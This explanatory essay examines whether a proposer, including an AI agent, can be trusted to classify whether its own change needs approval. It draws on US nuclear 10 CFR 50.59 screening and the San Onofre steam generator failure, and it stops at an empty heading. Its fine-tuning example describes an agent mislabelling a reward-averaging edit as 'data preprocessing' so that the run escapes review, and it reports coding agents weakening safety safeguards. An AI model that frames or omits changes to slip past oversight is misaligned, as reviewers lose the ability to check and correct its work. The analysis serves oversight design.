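# Whether an AI system that proposes a change can be trusted to classify its scope

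## When an AI system proposes a change, who decides whether it needs approval

Change control is how an organisation decides which alterations to a plant, a product or a piece of software may go ahead, and who has to agree to them first. Because most changes are small and approving each one separately is slow, many organisations and regulators use pre-approved classes. Someone in authority describes a set of changes in advance, and any change that fits the description may go ahead without separate approval. Somebody still has to decide whether each new change fits.

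The proposer, meaning the person, company or AI system that puts a change forward, often decides whether it needs approval. Owners of US nuclear plants screen their own changes in this way, and so do makers of medical devices. This arrangement makes sense because the proposer usually knows the change better than anyone else, but the proposer also usually benefits if the change is judged minor. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a code editor, now bring the same arrangement into AI development. An agent can draft a change to how a model is trained and also write the explanation of why the change doesn't need approval.

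### Safety and permission are separate questions

People easily confuse whether a change is safe with whether it needs approval, and this causes a lot of bad reasoning about small changes. A safe change may still need approval, and a change that stays within every limit of a pre-approved class can do damage because whoever wrote the limits did not foresee it.

Section 50.59 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations lets plant owners make some changes without asking. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, a staff paper for the commissioners, described the rule as a regulatory threshold and not as a test of whether a change is safe or acceptable. Crossing the threshold doesn't mean a change is unsafe or unacceptable, only that the decision moves to the approver, whoever must consent to changes outside the pre-approved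 class, such as a regulator, manager or review board. A proposer's claim that a change is harmless is therefore no reason to skip approval, because the approver has to judge that claim.

Screening is the first check of whether a change needs fuller evaluation or approval. Screening a change out means deciding at this point that it needs neither. The NRC Office of the Inspector General describes the nuclear process as a review of whether the rule applies, then screening, then the full evaluation, and finally documentation and reporting. Other systems have only one check.

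The screening analysis gives the written reasons for the result. US federal regulations (eCFR) require something similar at the evaluation step. Nuclear plant owners must keep a written evaluation giving the bases for deciding that a change needs no license amendment (a change to the plant's license that the NRC must approve beforehand). Without written reasons, an inspector who wants to test the result two years later has to redo the work.

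Screening can go wrong in two ways. Under-classification treats a change that needed approval as one that did not, while over-classification sends a change for approval unnecessarily. Both have drawbacks, but over-classification is easier to notice because the approver sees the trivial change and sends it back. An under-classified change never reaches the approver. Its only trace is a document in the proposer's own files arguing that approval was not needed, so the mistake goes unnoticed until someone reads the file or the change causes visible trouble. For any scheme of this kind, it is therefore worth asking who decides the class, on what evidence, and how a wrong answer would be discovered.

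### A fine-tuning run at 0.3% of compute

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually for a much shorter time and on narrower data, to change how it behaves, for example so that it writes better legal summaries or invents fewer references. Developers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total amount of calculation it uses.

In reinforcement learning, a common kind of fine-tuning, the model produces answers, a grader (a program or another AI model) scores them, and training adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The number that training increases is the reward signal. Two runs with the same data and compute can produce quite different models if their reward signals differ.

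The developer does not want a review meeting for every small run, so it issues a standing approval. A fine-tuning run may go ahead without review if it uses under 1% of the compute of the original training, draws only on approved data sources, and leaves the reward signal unchanged.

An AI agent now proposes a run that will use 0.3% of the original compute and only data from approved sources. The agent has also changed how the run averages a grader's scores, and its screening analysis lists that change under "data preprocessing", the heading for routine tidying of data before training.

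Suppose such an edit changes how a grader's scores are combined. The grader reads each answer five times, because a single reading is unreliable, and gives a score from 0 to 10 each time. The old code averages all five scores, while the new code drops the lowest as an outlier and averages the other four. An answer that scores 8 on every reading averages 8 under both methods. A second answer scores 9 four times and 1 once, because on one reading the grader notices an invented reference. Its average rises from 7.4 to 9, which moves it ahead of the first answer. Over thousands of answers, the edit shifts the advantage from sound work to work whose faults the grader usually misses.

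The edit could equally be an improvement. If the stray 1 came from a glitch in the grader, dropping it makes the score more accurate, and a reviewer might approve it in five minutes. That affects whether the change is safe, but not whether the run needed a reviewer.

Two of the three conditions yield to measurement. The developer's computing cluster keeps its own records of how much calculation each job uses, and a short script can compare the run's data files with the approved list. Neither check needs the agent's word for anything. (Somebody does have to settle whether the limit applies to each run or to a running total. Four runs at 0.3% come to 1.2%.)

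The third condition is different because the phrase "leaves the reward signal unchanged" can be interpreted in at least two ways. Under the narrow interpretation, the reward signal is the grader, which is still the same program with the same instructions. Under the broad interpretation, it is the final number that training pushes up, and that number has changed for every answer on which the five readings differ. The broad interpretation is surely the right one, because a developer would write such a condition to know when a run starts teaching the model something different. But reaching it takes a person or system that knows what the averaging step feeds into and thinks about what the condition is for.

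In practice, the decision may involve no human judgment. Suppose a program enforces the standing approval by reading a form that the agent fills in. If the form lists 0.3% in the compute field, approved names in the data field and "no change" in the reward field, the program starts the run. If the agent had entered the same edit under "reward", the program would have held the run for a reviewer. The agent's choice of heading determines whether a person reviews the run, and that heading is the program's only evidence for the decision.

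### How the agent's analysis can be wrong

The simplest possibility is that the agent made an honest mistake. It may have read "reward signal" narrowly and correctly reported that the grader is the same, or it may never have traced where the averaged scores go after the script writes them out. Readers can often spot this kind of error if the analysis gives its reasons. A knowledgeable reader who sees "the grader is unchanged, so the reward signal is unchanged" can tell exactly where the gap is, which is a good argument for requiring reasons as well as a ticked box.

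Omission is harder to catch. Here the analysis covers the compute, the data and the length of the run but not the averaging step, and every sentence in it can be true. Reading it more carefully will not reveal the missing step; the reader needs the code itself or a change record that the agent did not write. Omission can also be unintentional. An agent that condenses edits to forty files into half a page has to leave most of them out, and a step that looks like housekeeping is among the first things it drops.

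A slanted description of a change includes all the facts but words them to suggest that the change belongs to the class that needs no approval. For example, "Data preprocessing: remove outliers from score files" is accurate in that the scores are data, in a sense, and the script does remove outliers from them. A reviewer who skims the headings will pass over the change, though asking what the cleaned-up scores are for would make them stop. A description by someone who did not propose the change would quickly expose the slant, because a neutral describer would have little reason to choose that heading.

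It is often impossible to tell from a proposal's text alone whether a misclassification was an honest error or slanted framing. An agent might write "data preprocessing" because of a misunderstanding, or because its training favoured whatever wording gets a task finished. Either way, the run fell outside the class and should have gone to a reviewer, but the remedy depends on the cause. A sharper definition of "reward signal" would prevent many honest errors. It would do much less to prevent slanted framing, because a proposer with a reason to call changes minor can slant its description to fit the new definition too.

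### How much research agents already finish alone

Agents increasingly write the code for the changes they propose, so engineers lose the chance to catch most of these mistakes while writing it themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that, when the company's researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

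EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models are not the only possible cause of the rise. The cause makes little difference to the question of who classifies changes, because a larger share of the delegated work now finishes without anyone stepping in, whether the agents improved or the researchers got better at choosing what to delegate.

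Human intervention in an agent's work also gives people a chance to notice unexpected changes. OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), found that over the preceding six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Each time, a person looked at unfinished work, usually for an unrelated reason, and might have asked why the score-averaging code had changed. As agents complete more tasks unaided, these chances become rarer, and reviewers have to rely more on what the agent writes down.

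The volume of work pushes the same way. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, or about 46 hours for each person to monitor, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Runtime measures activity and is a poor guide to quality, but no one can read 46 hours of work in a day. Researchers must therefore depend heavily on the agents' summaries, including their screening analyses.

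How much to trust an agent's account of its work may depend on the task. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI put the agents' unaided success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and at 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. An agent can write an equally fluent account in either case. Neither rate measures how well agents classify the scope of a change, which is a different skill that needs its own evidence.

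OpenAI maintains in its September post that people still set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". That may well be true of large decisions, but a standing approval exists so that nobody has to decide about small ones, and the fine-tuning run in the example would go ahead well below the level those people monitor. Some agents do ask first. The Rundown AI relays a case from the AI developer Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. A person made that decision because Claude asked. The agent in the fine-tuning example concludes that it doesn't need to ask, so the run goes ahead without a person deciding on it.

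Agents' changes are not always trivial. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in an incident report of 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

Nuclear plants and medical devices come next because proposers in both industries have screened their own changes for decades under written rules, with some well-documented failures. AI developers and AI agents follow because they are starting to do the same screening with much less experience of how it goes wrong.

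## How US nuclear plant owners screen their own changes

Nuclear plants change all the time because parts wear out, suppliers stop making them, and engineers find better ways to run a system. Section 50.59 (10 CFR 50.59), a rule dating from 1962, lets owners make some of these changes without asking the NRC. The owner checks each change against the plant's safety report (formally the final safety analysis report), which the owner must keep up to date. It describes the plant and contains the analyses showing that the plant can withstand a list of accidents. The NRC relied on those analyses when it licensed the plant, so it wants to review beforehand any change that might undermine them.

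Most owners base their process on guidelines written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, according to NRC guidance on the rule. Under NEI's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), known in the industry as NEI 96-07, the owner first establishes that a change is safe and effective, and only then determines whether it needs a license amendment.

### One replacement motor, step by step

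Suppose a plant has a backup pump that sends water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. The steam generators are large heat exchangers that carry heat away from the reactor. The accident analyses in the safety report assume that the pump reaches full flow within 60 seconds, and in tests it takes 50. The maker of its motor has gone out of business, and the pump takes 65 seconds with the best available replacement motor.

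The owner first checks whether 10 CFR 50.59 applies. Some changes fall under more specific regulations, such as those for security and emergency plans. Ordinary maintenance also falls outside the rule, so an owner could install an identical motor without any screening. The new motor in this example is different, so the rule applies. The owner also checks the technical specifications, which are operating limits that form part of the license. They don't contain the 60-second figure in this example, but if they did, the owner would need a license amendment whatever the later steps showed.

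Next, in screening, the owner asks whether the change adversely affects a design function, which is roughly a task that the safety report describes a piece of equipment performing and that the accident analyses depend on. A pump that needs 65 seconds can't do what the analyses assume, so the change goes on to evaluation. With a motor that took 58 seconds, the owner could have screened the change out, even though the pump would be slower than before. The size of the overshoot doesn't matter at this stage, so 61 seconds leads to an evaluation just as 90 seconds does.

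In the evaluation, the owner answers eight questions from the rule. A single yes means that the change needs a license amendment.

| Would the change... | Answer for the slower pump |
|---|---|
| 1. make an accident covered in the safety report more than minimally more frequent? | No. The pump stands idle until something else has gone wrong. |
| 2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely? | No. The new motor fails to start 3 times in 10,000 attempts, against 2 for the old one. |
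| 3. more than minimally increase the consequences (the radiation dose) of an accident covered in the report? | No. The calculated dose stays the same. |
| 4. more than minimally increase the consequences of an equipment malfunction covered in the report? | No. If the pump fails, a second pump takes over, as before. |
| 5. create the possibility of a different type of accident? | No. |
| 6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result? | No. The new motor can fail to start, and so could the old one. |
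| 7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | No. Peak pressure in the reactor's cooling system rises a little but stays under its limit. |
| 8. depart from an analysis method described in the report? | No. The owner repeated the calculation with the same method. |

Engineers need a number to agree on what counts as "minimal." For question 2, NEI proposed counting anything up to a doubling as minimal. In NRC's draft *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2000), the staff accepted that figure for individual components only. The new motor fails 1.5 times as often as the old one, so it passes question 2. The restriction to individual components matters because doubling the failure rate of a plant's whole emergency power system would probably raise the frequency of a station blackout (the loss of all AC power)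 by more than 10%, which is too much under question 1. The industry acknowledged this in a draft reply enclosed with a South Carolina utility's letter, *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1095* (Byrne, 2000).

Question 8 stops an owner from changing the answer to question 7 simply by switching to a more favorable calculation method. Suppose the old method had put the peak pressure slightly over the limit, and newer software with less pessimistic assumptions put it back under. The answer to question 7 would change from yes to no even though the pump was no better. Under question 8, switching methods counts as a departure unless the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. Small adjustments within the old method are acceptable if the results are conservative or essentially the same.

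Since every answer for the slower pump is no, the owner writes up the evaluation, installs the motor and tells the NRC afterwards. If any answer were yes, the owner would have to apply for a license amendment. It could sometimes install the motor while waiting, at its own risk, but could not put it into service until the NRC approved the amendment.

### What the NRC gets to see

How much the NRC learns about a change depends on where the process stops. If the owner applies for an amendment, the NRC reviews the whole case beforehand. If the owner evaluates the change and answers no to all eight questions, the NRC receives a summary, which Thompson noted can come up to two years later. If the owner screens the change out, NRC staff read the screening analysis only if an inspector samples it.

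An owner can also miss a change altogether. The NRC calls it a "de facto change" when a plant has come to differ from its safety report and nobody has evaluated the difference. This can happen when a part breaks and isn't repaired. Under the NRC staff's 1997 position, an owner that passes up the first good opportunity to repair something has in effect decided to run the plant that way, and must evaluate that decision like any other change.

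Thompson told the commissioners that the staff had concerns about only a small subset of the situations that owners evaluate, and that inspections showed evaluations improving after owners began using a 1989 industry guide. He gave no error rate, and good evaluations are weak evidence about the changes that owners never evaluate. Owners later applied the industry's 2002 guidance on digital upgrades inconsistently, and the NRC came to doubt how well it worked.

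A small sample is also likely to miss rare mistakes. Suppose an owner screens out 500 changes between two inspections, 10 of them wrongly, and an inspector reads 20 of those screenings chosen at random. The sample has about a 34% chance of including at least one of the 10 mistakes. An inspector who concentrates on important equipment should do better, but still has to spot the mistake in the owner's own account.

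### Why the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999

For three decades, the rule required owners to get NRC approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that replaced this wording, reprints it. A change met the definition if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", if a different type of accident or malfunction might become possible, or if a margin of safety shrank. Read literally, "may be increased" covers nearly every change, because an engineer can seldom rule out a tiny increase.

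In 1995 the NRC recognised that Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had been refuelled in a way that fell outside the analyses and assumptions in its safety report. The agency's staff then reviewed how well the system of owners screening their own changes worked, and found that they and the owners had interpreted the rule differently. According to Thompson, the staff held that uncertainty about an increase in probability was enough to require approval. The 1989 industry guide sometimes let an owner go ahead without approval even when the calculated release of radiation exceeded the figure in the safety report. The staff thought the guide generally sound but concluded that it did not comply with the rule on this point, and that owners who followed it there could face enforcement action.

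Many owners had based their programs on that guide. If the staff's reading was right, a conscientious engineer could have under-classified a change by following the standard instructions. Comparing the work of two owners who both used the guide would not have caught the error.

The review also exposed a weakness in using the safety report as the standard for screening changes. The rule covers only what the report describes, and the owner maintains the report. Some owners wanted to delete material they considered unimportant, which would have exempted later changes to that equipment from the rule. The staff's position was that owners could not remove material unless the plant itself had changed. The NRC had also contributed to the problem by not fully enforcing the requirement to update the reports, so some newer equipment and analyses were missing from them.

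The 1999 rule replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase", which let owners make more changes without the NRC's prior approval. The NRC also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" because people kept mistaking it for a judgment about safety. Questions 7 and 8 replaced the old test about margins of safety.

Other revisions closed ways around the rule. The NRC was concerned that an owner could revise an analysis, update the safety report to match, and later make an equipment change that passed because of the revised analysis. The new rule therefore treats a change of analysis method as a change to the plant. The agency had also worried about bundling, where an owner evaluates several changes together and the good effects of one hide the bad effects of another. It thought that treating methods this way removed much of that risk, and it left the details to guidance.

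Over-classification caused problems under the old wording, and NEI emphasized them. Owners prepared long evaluations of insignificant changes, and some dropped improvements because they didn't think a license amendment was worth the trouble. An owner who gives up on a better valve for that reason leaves the plant slightly worse than it could have been.

### The argument over "design function"

The new rule defined a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, a way of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the equipment will do its job. Records of anything outside the definition would stay in the owners' files. The rule did not define "design function". The NRC had decided that the rule would not take effect until 90 days after it issued guidance, so its staff and the industry had to settle the meaning in 2000.

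The NRC staff wanted "design function" to be a broad term. In its April 2000 draft, the NRC proposed that owners evaluate any change affecting a function that the safety report describes for a piece of equipment. The draft's list of design functions began with the words "include but are not limited to". If engineers needed new analyses or assessments to tell whether a change's effect was adverse, the owner was to evaluate the change instead of screening it out.

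The industry objected that a safety report describes many functions that have nothing to do with accidents, so the staff's reading would lead to many unnecessary evaluations. It also argued that nearly every plant change rests on some engineering assessment, so the staff's last test would have ended screening in practice. Byrne enclosed a draft reply that limited design functions to those the safety analyses rely on and others that support or affect them. Under that draft, only adverse effects would lead to an evaluation.

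Its main example was an emergency diesel generator that, according to the safety report, starts supplying power within 12 seconds. A change that delays the start from 10 seconds to 12 screens out because the analyses clearly still hold. A delay to 13 seconds requires an evaluation, even if the owner has new calculations showing that 13 seconds is harmless, because those calculations belong in the evaluation.

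This is a good test because someone unfamiliar with the plant could apply it using two numbers. The industry's text contained several other rules of the same kind. If a change had both good and bad effects, the owner had to evaluate it and could not use the good effects to offset the bad. A change also needed an evaluation if the owner had to rerun the accident analyses to show that the plant still met its requirements. Replacing an automatic action with a manual one, or analog controls with digital ones, counted as adverse without further argument.

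But much of the reply depended on the owner's opinion. The owner decides which functions the accident analyses rely on and whether an effect is beneficial, and engineers who have designed an improvement are likely to see it as beneficial. The phrase "reward signal" in the fine-tuning example has the same problem. Owners' judgments under the rule drew much wider attention after the replacement steam generators at the San Onofre plant in California failed early.

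NEI revised its guidance in response to NRC staff concerns, and the NRC endorsed the revised version in November 2000. NEI (2000) explains in a companion document that the agreed meaning of "design function" is wider than the formal functions on which a plant's design rests. So the plant owners' trade association drafted the boundary of the pre-approved class of changes, and the regulator accepted it after negotiating the wording. The same boundary applies when an AI system drafts the screening.

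### The July 2026 proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025, ordering a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. One result is *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal the NRC announced on 1 July 2026. Two of its provisions would change 10 CFR 50.59.

Under the first, owners could answer questions 1 and 2 using a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of many equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often they would lead to a serious accident. Its two main figures are how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large release of radioactive material would soon follow. The owner would run the model with and without the change and compare the results.

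A worse motor for the backup pump might fail to start 6 times in 10,000 attempts, three times the old rate. Only an increase of up to double the old rate counts as minimal, so today the owner would need an amendment. Under the proposal, the owner could run the risk model instead. If other pumps can do the same job, core damage might become only very slightly more frequent, and the owner could then judge the increase minimal.

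The proposal would allow this option only if the model fully covers the change and the NRC has found the model acceptable in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and defense in depth, which means keeping several independent protections so that no single failure is enough to cause an accident. The other six questions would stay as they are, and owners could keep using engineering judgment for the first two.

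Unlike a simple ratio, a risk model accounts for what the component does in the plant, and it replaces some argument with calculation. But the owner supplies some of its inputs, such as an estimate of how often a new motor will fail. An optimistic estimate can make the increase look minimal, and an inspector who reads only the final figure won't see that estimate.

The second provision would loosen question 8. An owner could set up a program for verification (checking that software solves its equations correctly), validation (checking that the equations match reality) and uncertainty quantification (estimating how far off the results might be). Once the NRC had approved the program for a particular analysis method, the owner could change that method without an amendment, as long as the new version met the program's criteria. The NRC describes this as a shift from evaluating each model to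 evaluating the process owners use to decide whether a model is credible.

The NRC used to be much stricter. In 1997 its staff held that an owner could not compare results from different methods, and had to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method. In 1999 the Commission said it would allow "only a small degree of flexibility" where a new method gave less cautious results. It now argues that computing has improved so much that newer methods often describe the plant more accurately than those in old safety reports, and that requiring an amendment discourages owners from adopting them. It also expects the provision to help new reactor designs, whose owners could refine their methods as operating data come in.

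This argument is reasonable, since an owner stuck with a crude method may make worse decisions. But the owner chooses when to switch. In the example where the old method put the peak pressure over its limit, the owner has a reason to look for a new one, and would have much less reason if the result were comfortably within the limit. Under the current rule, the owner needs NRC approval for that switch unless the agency has already approved the new method for that use. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve the program for judging methods in advance, and the owner would judge each new method itself. A flaw in the program could then affect every later decision made under it. Even with a sound program, an owner could get wrong answers by applying it badly, and the NRC would need inspectors to look for that.

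The NRC has anticipated some of this. It rejected a single generic program because reactors and analysis methods differ too much. Each method would need its own approved process, with stricter checks where an error would carry more risk. Much would depend on how narrowly the NRC defined each approval.

The NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 16 July under docket NRC-2025-0975 (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). Comments closed on 31 August, and the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December (Nuclear News, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, 2026). The rule was not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on using test data from government reactor projects, as the first major change to reactor regulations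 finalized under the executive order. Until a final rule takes effect, owners must still answer all eight questions as the NRC wrote them in 1999.

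## The San Onofre steam generators

The San Onofre nuclear plant in California had two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, whose steam generators were wearing out by the early 2000s. Southern California Edison, the plant's operator, decided to replace all four generators at an expected cost of about $680 million and hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build the new ones. Edison concluded under 10 CFR 50.59 that, apart from a few specific items, the replacement needed no license amendment, and it installed the generators in 2010 and 2011. Unit 3 had run for 11 months on its new generators when a tube leaked, and Edison never restarted either reactor. The NRC's inspector general and the agency's staff each reviewed how Edison had classified the change and reached different conclusions.

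### The replacement and the leak

A steam generator at San Onofre held more than 9,000 U-shaped tubes. Radioactive water from the reactor flows inside the tubes and boils the clean water around them, so a hole in a tube lets radioactive water into the steam.

The new generators were as tall as the old ones and did the same job, but their design differed. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014), each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, weighed almost 24 tons more, and used a different tube alloy and redesigned anti-vibration bars, the metal strips that hold the tubes steady.

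Edison told the NRC in 2006 that it would make the replacement under 10 CFR 50.59. The environmental group Friends of the Earth later pointed out that a design specification required the supplier to provide an engineering evaluation justifying replacement without NRC approval. On that account, the company designing the generators also had to help argue that they fell inside the pre-approved class. In *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, the NRC's 2015 answer to a petition from the group, Dean saw nothing improper in designing a change to fit the rule. NEI's guidance expressly allows an owner to redesign a change so that it doesn't need approval.

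Edison applied to amend its technical specifications on two matters, the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes and the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. The NRC approved the amendments in June 2009. Edison screened everything else itself and sent three matters on to evaluation, all of them changes of analysis method. It therefore marked the first seven of the rule's eight questions "N/A" and answered no to the eighth, which concerns methods. It never evaluated the extra tubes and new bars under question 2, which asks whether a malfunction has become more likely, because it had already screened them out.

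Three inspectors from the NRC's regional office visited in August and September 2009, just before installation began. They reviewed 35 items, including the Unit 2 steam generator package, and found no issues.

Operators shut down Unit 3 on January 31, 2012, because of the leak. Edison estimated the resulting dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit. The damage inside the generators was much more worrying. The NRC's *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) reports that over 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn against each other. Eight tubes then failed pressure tests, so they could have failed in some accidents. Unit 2 had two tubes with similar wear. Edison asked to run that reactor at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days, but retired the plant in June 2013, before the NRC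 had decided.

### What Edison left out of the screening

The inspector general compared Edison's screening with the plant's safety report and found at least 14 changed analysis methods that the screening did not list. An experienced NRC inspector who made the same comparison thought that Edison should have screened and evaluated at least 15 of the 41 computer codes in the relevant part of the report.

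It is unknown whether any of the 14 would have required an amendment. The NRC's reactor office told the inspector general in August 2014 that it lacked the information to say. Edison might have had good reasons to screen some of them out, but the rule doesn't require owners to keep records of screenings, so there might never have been any records to check.

A specialist from NRC headquarters reviewed the package in 2012 and missed the omissions. He checked that the changes Edison had listed also appeared in the safety report, but not that every change in the safety report was on Edison's list. He told the inspector general that he had not noticed the missing ones. Only the second check can reveal an omission, and it doesn't take deep engineering knowledge, since most of the work is matching two lists.

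The 2009 inspectors had the same opportunity. One of them, on roughly his second inspection of this kind, spent two or three days on the package and remembered going through the screening line by line. When the inspector general's staff showed him some of the missing methods, he said he would have expected to see them there. An NRC branch chief who reviewed the package later thought a routine inspection didn't allow enough hours to review it well.

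US plants average about 475 screenings and about five full evaluations per reactor per year. At that rate, San Onofre's two reactors would have produced about 2,850 screenings in the three years between inspections. The 2009 inspection team read 15 of the changes that Edison had screened out. The team did select the steam generator package for review, but it missed what was wrong with it.

Edison's other mistake concerned a method it did list. The original stress calculations used a computer program called ANSYS, and those for the new generators used ABAQUS. Edison treated the switch as a small adjustment to the old method, relying on sample calculations in which the two programs agreed to within 1%. It therefore never addressed whether the NRC had approved ABAQUS for this use, which is the test for a different method under question 8.

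NRC inspectors decided in 2012 that ABAQUS was a different method. Because the NRC had approved it for similar applications at other plants, they concluded that Edison would not have needed an amendment. They recorded a minor violation for the faulty written evaluation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General objected that the rule requires approval for the "intended" application, not just a similar one. The engineer who had closed the matter conceded that his inspection plan was "probably flawed" on this point. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office, however, was inclined to agree with Edison that it had changed only an element of a method.

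The regulator's own specialists disagreed about how to classify a fairly ordinary software change. That partly excuses Edison's choice, but not its failure to address the approval question in its reasons. A reader who knew the test for a different method could have noticed that omission in 2009.

### Whether Edison needed an amendment

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had missed an opportunity in 2009 and had no assurance that its inspectors were right to accept Edison's conclusion. The former deputy head of the regional office thought that Edison should have requested an amendment, because harsh flow conditions and weak tube support together increased the likelihood of a malfunction more than minimally. He also thought that the NRC would never have approved the design.

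Dapas and colleagues thought Edison's conclusion was consistent with the rule. They called the ABAQUS violation minor because there was "no reasonable likelihood" that the change would ever have needed approval. They also considered the paperwork problems unrelated to the leak, which they traced to a design error that nobody had recognized when Edison did its evaluation.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. The answer to question 2 is yes with the true flow conditions and no with the figures Edison had in 2009. The former deputy head was explicitly judging with hindsight, and some of his colleagues thought that Edison might have broken the rule but deserved leniency because of what it could have known at the time. Hindsight doesn't settle the separate issue of the 14 unlisted methods. The acting head of the reactor office said he could not conclude either way without knowing how Edison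 had dealt with them. The NRC never gave a formal ruling, because Dean found the Friends of the Earth petition moot after the plant closed permanently.

### An error inside the analysis

When a mixture of steam and water flows fast enough past a bundle of tubes, the tubes can start to vibrate violently, a condition called fluid-elastic instability. Designers fit anti-vibration bars to prevent it. At the time, they focused on stopping sideways movement, out of the plane of each tube's U-shape, and assumed that this would also control movement within that plane. The tubes at San Onofre moved within the plane and wore against each other. According to Dapas and colleagues, this was the first known case in a nuclear steam generator worldwide.

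Mitsubishi's computer models had also miscalculated the flow conditions, so the design seemed to have much more margin than it had. An NRC inspection of Mitsubishi found poor control over how its design section and research center worked together on the flow and vibration analyses.

Edison's screening took the results of that engineering as given. Likewise, if the supplier of the replacement pump motor in the earlier example had wrongly calculated 58 seconds instead of 65, the owner would have compared 58 with the 60-second limit and screened the change out. A more careful engineer or an independent one would have done the same if they had worked from the supplier's number. A former head of the NRC's regional office told the inspector general that if an owner's design inputs "say the right things, it will pass 50.59".

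Dapas and colleagues therefore placed the failure outside the screening. NRC rules separately require an owner to have a design checked by people who did not produce it, and that check should come before any screening. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the flow and vibration design. Placing the failure there is a fair reading of the rules, but it means that a screening is only as reliable as an earlier check that someone else was supposed to make. Having a different person or an AI system classify the change would not correct an error in the analysis they all rely on.

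It is less clear whether anyone could have recognized the error. The former deputy head of the regional office said Edison knew that some flow velocity calculations looked wrong and used its engineering judgment to accept them. Another regional manager said all the signs were that Edison did not know about the fault in Mitsubishi's code. NRC investigators did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee had deliberately given inspectors incomplete information.

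In passages of its root cause report published by Friends of the Earth (2013), Mitsubishi acknowledged that its design team knew the void fraction (the share of the flow's volume that is steam) would be higher than in earlier designs. The team considered several changes to lower it but made none of them. One difficulty was that the changes might make it harder to justify the generators under 10 CFR 50.59.

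Edison denied this in a statement that Kearney reposted in *Southern California Edison Comments on MHI Evaluation of San Onofre Nuclear Plant*. It said that it had never rejected a change to the void fraction because of the rule, and that Mitsubishi's own analysis had found the conditions acceptable. Both companies had an interest in where the blame fell, and Mitsubishi listed the rule as only one of several difficulties. If Mitsubishi's account is right, the wish to stay inside the pre-approved class had influenced the design years before anyone wrote a screening analysis.

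### Whether prior review would have caught it

The officials the inspector general interviewed were split on whether stricter NRC oversight might have prevented the failure, though Utility Dive reported the inspector general's findings as showing that it might have.

The former head of the regional office thought a license review would have led to good questions. The design allowed a void fraction of up to 95%, he said, and no other plant exceeded 90%, so a reviewer would have wanted to know why. The reviewer could have asked without knowing anything about in-plane vibration. A license amendment would also have brought public notice and a chance for outsiders to request a hearing.

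The deputy head of the region in 2014 doubted that a review would have helped, because reviewers may accept the output of an owner's model and would not find an error in the model itself. The acting head of the reactor office agreed that a review would probably have missed the problem. The NRC's review guidance at the time was vague about vibration in steam generator tubes, and in 2015 the available design tools still did not fully cover in-plane instability. The amendments the NRC approved for San Onofre in 2009 concerned other matters, so they don't show what a full review would have found.

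Owners had replaced steam generators at 53 plants under 10 CFR 50.59 and at six with a license amendment, but in-plane instability appeared only at San Onofre. One failure is too few to show that either route is safer.

The strongest evidence for review comes from the 2012 investigation, when an NRC researcher built an independent model of the flow in the new generators and got results inconsistent with those Edison relied on. He built it after the tubes had failed, when he had good reason to examine the flow, and a reviewer in 2008 might not have done the same. A review would have been much more likely to find the error if it included a fresh calculation, because a reviewer who looked only at Mitsubishi's results would probably have asked about the void fraction and received a reassuring answer based on the same faulty model.

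In 2015 the NRC staff began writing guidance for a check that would take less work. A reviewer would first compare a new steam generator with designs that had run successfully, and would examine the calculations in detail only if it fell well outside that experience. The staff wanted inspectors to be able to use the guidance even for replacements that had not been submitted to the NRC for approval.

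## AI systems that draft nuclear change screenings

Some software can now draft the screening analysis that a plant engineer used to write. An engineer still proposes the change, and the owner is still responsible for the result, but the AI system writes the reasons from the engineer's description of the change. This is probably the closest working counterpart to the fine-tuning example, in which one agent both made the change and explained why nobody needed to review it.

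### How Nuclearn's tool works

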